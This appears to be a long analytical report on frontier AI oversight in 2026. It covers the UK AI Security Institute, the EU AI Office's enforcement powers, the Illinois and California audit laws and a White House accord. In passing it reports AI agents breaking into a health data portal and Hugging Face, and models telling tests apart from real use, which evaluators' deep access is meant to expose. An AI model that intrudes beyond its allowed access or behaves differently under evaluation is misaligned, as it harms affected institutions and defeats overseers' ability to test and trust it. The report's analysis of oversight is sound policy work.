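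The Institute could mildly sanction developers that withhold models by naming them all publicly, but the government gives up most of this advantage. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the Institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to take part, but it also lets them refuse without the public knowing.

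Parliament has also had trouble scrutinising the Institute. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that the Institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and that the date it eventually proposed fell in a parliamentary recess. MPs will want more cooperation from the Institute if they are asked to give it more power.

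### Developers' credits for the Biosecurity Lab

The October package also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their AI models. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London life sciences company, will contribute as partners.

The credits could be worth twice the lab's public funding at face value, but they probably cost the donors less to supply. For example, if a developer spends 40p on computing for every £1 it charges, £200 million of credits costs it £80 million. The lab can spend the credits only on the donors' models, and may build its methods and software around them. If the credits ran out, the lab would have to pay full price or start again with another supplier.

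Whether this creates a conflict of interest depends on what the lab does. It would have to judge Anthropic if it measured how far Claude would help somebody make an unusual virus, but not if it only used Claude to spot that virus in hospital data. Eastern Eye reports that details of the lab's remit have yet to emerge, but that it will identify risks including those that more powerful AI systems could create. If that covers the donors' models, the lab would be assessing companies that provide much of its resources. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat found that who pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports.

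The credits go to the lab, and the Institute's extra £120 million comes from the taxpayer. This separate funding is a safeguard, but the same minister speaks for both bodies and, if they want the lab to succeed, has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the lab's donors over the Institute's findings. The government had already mixed these roles in February 2025, when it announced the Institute's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth.

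Two facts count against the worst suspicions about the credits. The companies offered them after the Institute had published its August findings, so criticism had not put them off. Having two donors also makes it harder for either one to threaten the lab on its own. HM Treasury presents the credits as a vote of confidence but does not set out their terms. The government could reduce the risk by fixing the amount and duration in a contract, denying donors any say over publication, and leaving all tests of the donors' models to the Institute.

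### Proposals for legal powers

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government had not introduced that law by the end of November 2026. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers. She answered in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use. This approach suits a tool for reading X-rays, which a health regulator can check. It suits a general model less well, because the same model may help both doctors and hackers.

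The government's tone has since changed more than its policy. Narayan said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and in the accompanying announcement it promised to examine stronger legal protections. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

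On 18 November the House of Commons published the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British safeguards. One is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and others concern independent verification of safety claims, incident reporting and a power to stop. Twelve days later Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the Institute. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, but Downing Street's account of his plans includes no legal duty to submit a model.

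Supporters of a duty can point to September, when one company's decision alone denied the Institute access to a leading model. Voluntary testing also lets developers choose what to submit and when, so the riskiest model may go untested. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. For AI, Britain instead has more than a hundred experts but no law for them to enforce.

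LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that the Institute's expertise makes it the natural regulator. Making it the regulator would save time, because a new body would have to compete for the same few specialists. But a developer may be less candid with testers who can also punish it, a concern that also applies to CAISI and the export office in Washington. A separate regulator could instead hold the power to demand access and leave the testing to the Institute.

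A harder objection is that Britain may not have enough to withhold. Suppose a developer makes £400 million a year from British customers. A two-week wait for a test would cost it about £15 million, and a three-month ban for refusing would cost £100 million, so it would normally take the test. Now suppose the American government forbids it to share the model, and the developer makes £5 billion a year outside the United States. Losing those customers for 18 days, as long as the American order against Anthropic lasted, would cost about £247 million, so the developer would accept the £100 million British ban instead.

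The Mythos 5.1 case is harder still for the law's supporters. Britain could most easily require a test before a company offers a model to British customers, but that requirement would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain. Such a requirement would still be useful against a developer that sold a model in Britain and refused testing for its own convenience.

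Models can also cause harm in countries where nobody sells them. Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. To test such systems before they do damage, Britain would need access to models that American companies are still developing in the United States, and the American government controls whether foreign bodies get that access. Burnham hopes to agree common principles, including checks by independent experts, at the G20 summit Britain will host in November 2027, but President Trump has already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

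## How the EU AI Office enforces the AI Act with a small staff

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that Britain's Institute lacks. It can demand documents and model access from developers, fine them, and require them to take a model off the European market. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. To use them well, the Office has to judge claims about frontier AI from companies that know far more about their own models than it does.

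### Which models face extra duties

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's *General FAQ* uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model generating text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Providers of these models in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Some open-source models are exempt from part of these requirements.

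Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from the most advanced abilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely. These risks would be hard to measure directly, so Article 51 uses compute as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can change the threshold too, and says in *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* that the threshold is under review. As training methods become more efficient, any fixed threshold becomes less reliable.

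Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Advance notice matters because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass 10^25 FLOP in less than three days. A company planning such a run knows beforehand that it will cross the threshold, so the Office should be notified before the model exists.

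The provider can contest the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that show the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require these arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a developer whose expensive training run produced a weak model could submit its test results. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the stricter duties apply. A provider whose model the Commission designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

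This arrangement saves the Office a lot of work. A number settles most cases, and a company that disagrees has to produce the evidence.

### The duties for the most advanced models

Under Article 55, which RGPD reproduces, the provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. In addition, it must report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's list of risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

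These are the safety conditions that the American chip rules lacked. But Article 55 doesn't specify how many testers a developer needs, how long they should test, or what results should delay a release.

### From a question to a fine

The Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission calls the "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It held these dialogues for a year before it could impose penalties.

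| Step | What the Commission can require | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Documents and other information needed to assess compliance | A stated purpose, legal basis and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, including source code | Consultation of the AI Board, and either insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate |
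| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Compliance with basic duties, or steps to reduce a systemic risk | For systemic risks, an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Limited availability, withdrawal or recall | A finding that this is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

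A provider must answer an information request under Article 91, and remains responsible if its lawyers send incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough to determine whether the provider complies, the Office can test the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so.

The Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so the company can't watch the tests and learn what the evaluators are looking for. Deep access has become more valuable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*. An evaluator who can inspect and change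 a model's internal state is more likely to notice this than one who only reads its answers.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and the appointment of a European representative, without first carrying out an evaluation. Article 93 doesn't list Article 55, which contains the safety duties, alongside them. To demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission first needs an evaluation that raises serious concern, so enforcing the safety duties depends most on the step that requires the most expertise. However, the Commission can also fine a provider directly for breaching Article 55, or make commitments that the provider offers during a structured dialogue legally binding.

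If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings. This is similar in speed to the American order against Anthropic, but the Commission has to identify a rule that the provider appears to have broken.

### How much a fine would hurt

For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in the preceding financial year, the maximum fine under Article 101 is:

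**0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million**

For companies with an annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because that is more than 3 per cent of their turnover. A company with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined 30 per cent of it, compared with 3 per cent, or about eleven days' turnover, for the larger provider.

Suppose the larger provider thinks the Office has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a breach and imposing the full fine. The expected fine is then €120 million, so skipping a safety measure is still profitable if it gains the company more than that. A fast-growing company also benefits because the maximum fine is based on last year's turnover. If its turnover has since tripled to €60 billion, the maximum fine is only 1 per cent of its current turnover.

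A market restriction could cost the provider more than a fine. If the provider makes a fifth of its €20 billion in annual sales in the EU, eight weeks off the market would cost it about €615 million, slightly more than the largest fine. The restriction would also stop the risky product from reaching European customers, which a fine doesn't do.

Fines may come years after a breach. The provider can see the evidence and has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, and that period restarts whenever the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, up to a limit of ten years. Court proceedings can extend that limit, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

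The Commission has at least shown that it will fine large American companies. In July 2026, it fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, the Digital Markets Act (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

### The first requests for information

The Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler says each request was titled "Simple request for information". That heading may mislead because companies don't have to answer a simple request about some AI systems, but Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to supply the information.

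According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. None had published the required summary of its training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. Other requests covered safety, specifically how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how providers monitor use after release.

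The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that identifies two of them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests to these two companies followed break-ins by their models at Hugging Face and elsewhere that summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the Office judged these insufficient. Britain's Institute could only have asked the companies to volunteer more.

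These accounts describe the Office asking questions, which is the part of enforcement that requires the fewest resources. They don't yet show whether the Office can follow up a disputed answer with an evaluation, or get a developer to change its safeguards based on the results.

### Where the expertise comes from

The Commission says the Office has built the structures and skills to use its powers, but does not say how many people this involves. The Office's arrangements suggest it expects to need help. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and national authorities, and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, which may lead to an evaluation. Whistleblowers and companies that build on a provider's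 model can also report problems, which is less work for the Office than looking for them itself.

The Commission can hire evaluators in three ways. It can advertise for experts and keep a standing list of those who qualify, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy evaluations through the EU's public procurement rules. A standing list would help most in an emergency, because the Commission could choose from it without holding a new competition.

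Before it appoints an evaluator, the Commission has to consider whether the candidate shares ownership, staff or resources with AI companies, and whether it has had contracts with them during at least the previous 12 months. The provider being evaluated can object to the choice. These rules don't automatically exclude someone who recently worked for a developer. A ban might leave too few candidates, since much of the experience of testing frontier models comes from working with the companies that make them. But the Commission will need to decide how much recent income from a developer should disqualify a candidate.

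According to etailment, the Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. These would make it less dependent on the developers' equipment, but it would still need people who can design good tests.

### The Code of Practice and the case for principles

A provider can show that it meets its duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Article 55 requires a company that follows neither the Code nor a recognised European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Signing also offers some protection, because the Commission must take commitments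 under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The developer does most of the safety assessment. It decides how to test its model, writes down the results and explains why its safeguards are good enough. The Office reads the explanation and asks questions.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) makes the best case for starting this way. A principle might require frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule would prescribe a particular testing protocol. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage superficial compliance. The paper recommends that governments begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outsiders closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build their own capacity. The requirements should become more specific as knowledge improves.

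Schuett and colleagues base their argument on the assumptions that safety practices are still immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Because they also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, they want close supervision. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

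The assumption about judging practices is the most doubtful for a small office. The August requests illustrate the problem. Officials can check whether a company has published a training summary by looking for one, but to decide whether its adversarial testing was adequate, they need to know what a good attacker would have tried. Principles make the law easier for the regulator to draft but add work to every case afterwards. Without the extra capacity that Schuett and colleagues call for, the Office could accept anything a developer writes as long as it is well presented.

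The objection that developers set their own standard is partly unfair, because the Commission assesses whether the Code is adequate and can reject a provider's explanation. The Office can also compare companies. If five developers test for a dangerous ability and a sixth doesn't, the Office can ask the sixth why. But comparison fails if all six skip the test, and competition gives each of them a reason to do so. The phrase "state of the art" in Article 55 won't help much either if the companies under supervision are the only ones doing the work that defines it.

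The Office could reduce this danger by turning good practice into minimum rules as it learns. For example, it could let developers choose their testing methods but require an independent evaluator to repeat the most important tests.

### What compute does and does not do here

The Office uses compute to identify whom to regulate, but it can't withhold compute from them. American companies supply most of the chips, and the EU's public supercomputers matter much more to researchers and start-ups than to frontier developers. A provider that breaches Article 55 keeps its data centres and can train its next model while the Commission investigates.

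The Office has leverage over developers because they want access to European customers. That leverage depends on how well a developer could do by selling only elsewhere. A developer that makes a fifth of its turnover in the EU has good reason to cooperate, but one that makes 2 per cent there might leave, especially if compliance would delay its releases everywhere.

Compute figures also give the Office little independent information, because providers normally report their own training runs. Checking those reports against cloud companies' records, as Heim and colleagues proposed, would be useful mainly for models near the compute threshold, since nobody doubts that the leading models exceed it.

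### Models used only inside a company

Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A model can cause harm during this period if it escapes a test, or if the company uses it to build more powerful successors with little human supervision.

Several lawyers believe the Act largely excludes these models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* cites Article 3(63), which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8), which exempts such activity from the Act. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues on similar grounds that incidents in controlled test environments may escape regulation. The summer's attacks began in such environments, and legal experts disagree about whether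 the Act applies to them.

There are also good arguments that the Act covers models used only inside a company. A company that uses a model every day to write its software is doing more than testing it, and Pistillo examines whether this could count as putting an AI system into service. The Commission considers some internal use to be placing a model on the market. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also cites Recital 97, under which the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A recital explains a law but does not create duties on its own. However, Article 55 itself refers to risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin before training has finished.

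Pistillo calls it an open question whether the research exclusion covers a company's internal use of a model. The exclusion seems most likely to apply to a short test before release, and least likely to apply to a model that a company runs for months as part of its business. It would help if the Commission specified which internal uses count as research, because a developer could otherwise describe almost any of them that way.

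Even if the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, the Office has less power over them. It could ask questions, demand access and perhaps impose a fine, but ordering the company to withdraw a model from sale would achieve little because the company isn't selling it.

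## Outside audits in US state laws and the White House accord

The EU's AI Office can hire outside experts when it decides to test a model. From 2028, Illinois will instead require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has rules for auditors but doesn't require any developer to use one. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes outside audits. The two state laws and the accord all rely on private specialists for checks that few government offices have the staff to do.

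### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The drafters borrowed much from earlier laws in California and New York, but the annual audit requirement was new, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Capitol News Illinois reports that New York required only one audit, when a developer became large enough to fall under its law.

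The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to have an annual audit if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Operations used in later fine-tuning count towards the 10^26 threshold.

The developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The Act is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

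The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor doesn't need approval from any state office. It needs only demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with frontier AI safety experts.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes and copies. The Daily Herald reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Some protection is necessary, because notes on how a company guards its weights would help a thief. But an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding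 that the developer disputes.

The auditor's report covers whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. It also lists the audit staff and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and details that affect security. The Act gives officials no explicit right to demand an unredacted report, but it exempts any they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some.

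Large developers must also send the agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such models, so Illinois law is clearer on this point.

### What a critical report can lead to

The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer skips the audit, makes a misleading statement about its safety work, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. A critical audit is not itself a violation, but the auditor's report could be evidence that the developer broke its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

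These sums are small for the companies concerned. In the earlier invented example, a developer saved $100 million by skipping a safety test. To take that much away, the Attorney General would have to prove 34 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $3 million penalty is 0.015 per cent of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 200 times as large.

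From 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts. The developer only has to file the statement and pay a fee, so the rule is weaker than the licence it resembles. Operating without a statement can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The fee may matter more than the statement, because it makes developers share the agency's costs of administering the Act. The agency could in principle use that money to hire specialists and build some of the enforcement capacity it lacks.

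Bad publicity is probably a greater threat to a developer than the penalties, since customers and investors can read the published summary. However, the developer writes the framework that the auditor uses to judge it. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must address but does not specify which test result should stop a release. If a developer promises little and keeps its promises, the auditor has to report that it complied. The auditor recommends only ways to better ensure compliance, so a weak framework could pass year after year.

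### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, told CIO Dive that AI models need more oversight as the public learns of their risks.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider an applicant's technical expertise, how it assesses risk and its independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance after a conflict of interest, a false statement in an audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. It will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best,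 but their employers would benefit from lenient auditors.

AB 1405 covers AI auditors more widely. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without joining a public register. SB 813 defines these audits as checks on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

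Legislators weakened one safeguard in AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The law also forbids auditors to take on a company if they have a relationship with it that would be expected to impair their independence, but an auditor who hopes to work there afterwards may not yet have such a relationship.

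| Question | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 if it is large | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The developer may | The developer may, at market rates under SB 813 |
| What can the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | SB 813 grants no access, so the contract decides |
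| Who sees the report? | The public and officials, with redactions | The audited company |
| What follows a bad report? | Possible penalties if it reveals a violation | No penalty under SB 813, but it could matter in a lawsuit |

The measure in the last row gives Californian developers a reason to hire an auditor voluntarily. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a recognised standard is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. Developers that expect to do well in an audit would gain some evidence that they took care, but those that expect to do badly have good reason not to request one.

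Illinois developers could hire organisations that California has designated, which would add a check on quality that the Illinois law lacks. But California's criteria are due in the same month that the Illinois audits begin, so the first Illinois audits may start before California has designated any organisations.

### A design for deeper audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose much more thorough audits than Illinois requires. Auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice. The comparison would expose a developer that promised too little in its framework.

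The audit would cover the whole company, because testing a single model can be misleading. A public model might pass every test while the company runs a more capable one internally, with poor security and nobody senior responsible for it.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2, which the paper recommends that the leading companies reach soon, requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

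The Illinois Act does not set a level. It requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but standards for outside assessment of frontier AI are still at an early stage. One auditor might read only the developer's documents while another also interviews its staff and tests its models, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

For deeper audits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internals, its training process, governance records, staff, and figures on how the company divides its compute. These figures would let an auditor check whether the company keeps a promise to use a certain share for safety. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on site, or an AI system could summarise material the company can't share directly.

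An audit's findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, combined with automatic monitoring and a new review after a major release or serious incident. By contrast, an Illinois audit completed in January might give little assurance about a model that the developer releases in June.

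To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they assess. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports this concern.

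Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This non-profit body would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's agency will have a similar power, but the state does not require developers to be audited.

The paper suggests writing audits into public procurement, so that a health service or defence department could buy only from developers that had passed. Anthropic resisted this kind of purchasing pressure from the Pentagon, but an audit is much easier to accept than the military uses it refused to allow.

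Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. But their proposals for independence and external oversight would also constrain those organisations, so self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the design.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects someone from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want this protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, since people who attack a model to find its flaws may otherwise risk a lawsuit. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify. The paper also warns against a liability gap, in which the protection leaves nobody responsible for harm.

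A different safe harbour could reward developers for disclosing their own breaches. Illinois protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but it doesn't promise a lower penalty to a developer that reports its own breach. A developer that admits breaking its framework for the first time could owe $1 million. If it hides the breach with a false statement and is caught, it could owe $1 million for the breach and $3 million for the statement. If the Attorney General always wins the maximum penalty, hiding the breach is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent.

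If the state cut the penalty for a disclosed breach to $200,000, hiding the breach would be cheaper only when the chance of discovery was below 5 per cent. The discount should apply only to the state's penalty, so that people harmed by the breach could still claim compensation under other laws. The state should also require the developer to fix the problem to get the discount, or a company could pay the lower penalty and continue the breach.

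### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's Sam Altman then pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could see a model while the company is still training it and watch how staff respond to a worrying result. This would partly provide the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues recommend, and would cover the internal models that pre-release tests can miss.

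It isn't clear whether either company has carried out its pledge. Three days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic promised to give access to the institute that had reviewed OpenAI's incidents. That is encouraging, but a company gives up less control by allowing a review of one incident than by letting outsiders stay. Better evidence would be a contract that guarantees a named evaluator access to unreleased models and the right to publish criticism.

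The contract should also say who can end the arrangement. If the developer can remove its evaluators at will, the evaluators have a reason to avoid offending it. Britain's Institute had tested Anthropic's models for years and still did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### What became of the 2023 commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies had already agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting weights and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the companies had done by the end of 2024.

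The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They split the commitment to protect model weights, for example, into three: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. The process produced 480 scores.

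The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, so it had much less time to act. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

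A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to publish what they did. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a commitment to protect weights made little sense for them.

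High scores are hard to interpret too. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results without any commitment, and the study has no comparison group to show what difference the commitments made. The study gives better evidence of a flaw in the commitments' design. They did not require companies to report their progress, so two years later outsiders still could not tell which promises had been kept, or whether a company had neglected an expensive precaution or taken it without saying so.

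Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, suit each company's business and be publicly verifiable. For instance, companies could publish a report six months after signing. This would make broken promises easier to notice, though it would not punish them.

### Judging the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

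The companies probably choose and pay their own auditors, as they will in Illinois. The accord itself sets no penalty for a bad report, so its value depends heavily on what the auditors can see and who else reads their findings.

One critic of the accord borrows a test from US reviews of foreign investments, in which the government sometimes approves a purchase subject to a security agreement. Such an agreement should be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

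The accord could be effective if its auditors look for the right things. A board committee that receives an auditor's warning can delay a release, and directors would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't been told. But if each company defines its own internal controls, the accord has the same weakness as the Illinois frameworks.

The external auditor makes the accord easier to verify than the 2023 commitments, which had no way to check compliance. Outsiders would benefit only if they learned the auditor's conclusions. An auditor who reports privately to the board can help a company that wants to improve, but gives rivals no assurance that the company is complying with the accord.

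Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton could demand chief executives' attention, which a small testing office cannot, but he would still need technical staff and a right to see the audits.

The accord is not enforceable. When a buyer breaks a foreign-investment agreement, the government can impose penalties or force a sale, but the accord provides no comparable remedy. The threat of another order like the one against Anthropic in June might encourage the companies to cooperate, but it is a poor way to enforce the accord because officials could issue or withhold an order regardless of whether a company had kept its promises.

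The case for a voluntary agreement is that it can start quickly and adapt as companies learn which controls work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than avoiding legal risk, and follow similar practices in several countries. The accord also binds direct competitors to the same promise, which reduces the disadvantage of being the only one paying for an audit. Even companies that would accept a law might reasonably prefer to begin now, since Congress could take years to pass one.

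State law might give some of these promises legal force. Illinois requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices into their frameworks, and can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote the accord's controls into its framework, the Attorney General could enforce them from 2028, though only with penalties of up to $3 million. The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit, because the state accepts federal rules as a substitute only if they require audits at least as strict as its own.

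## Two experiments in Gujarat on paying auditors and using scarce inspectors

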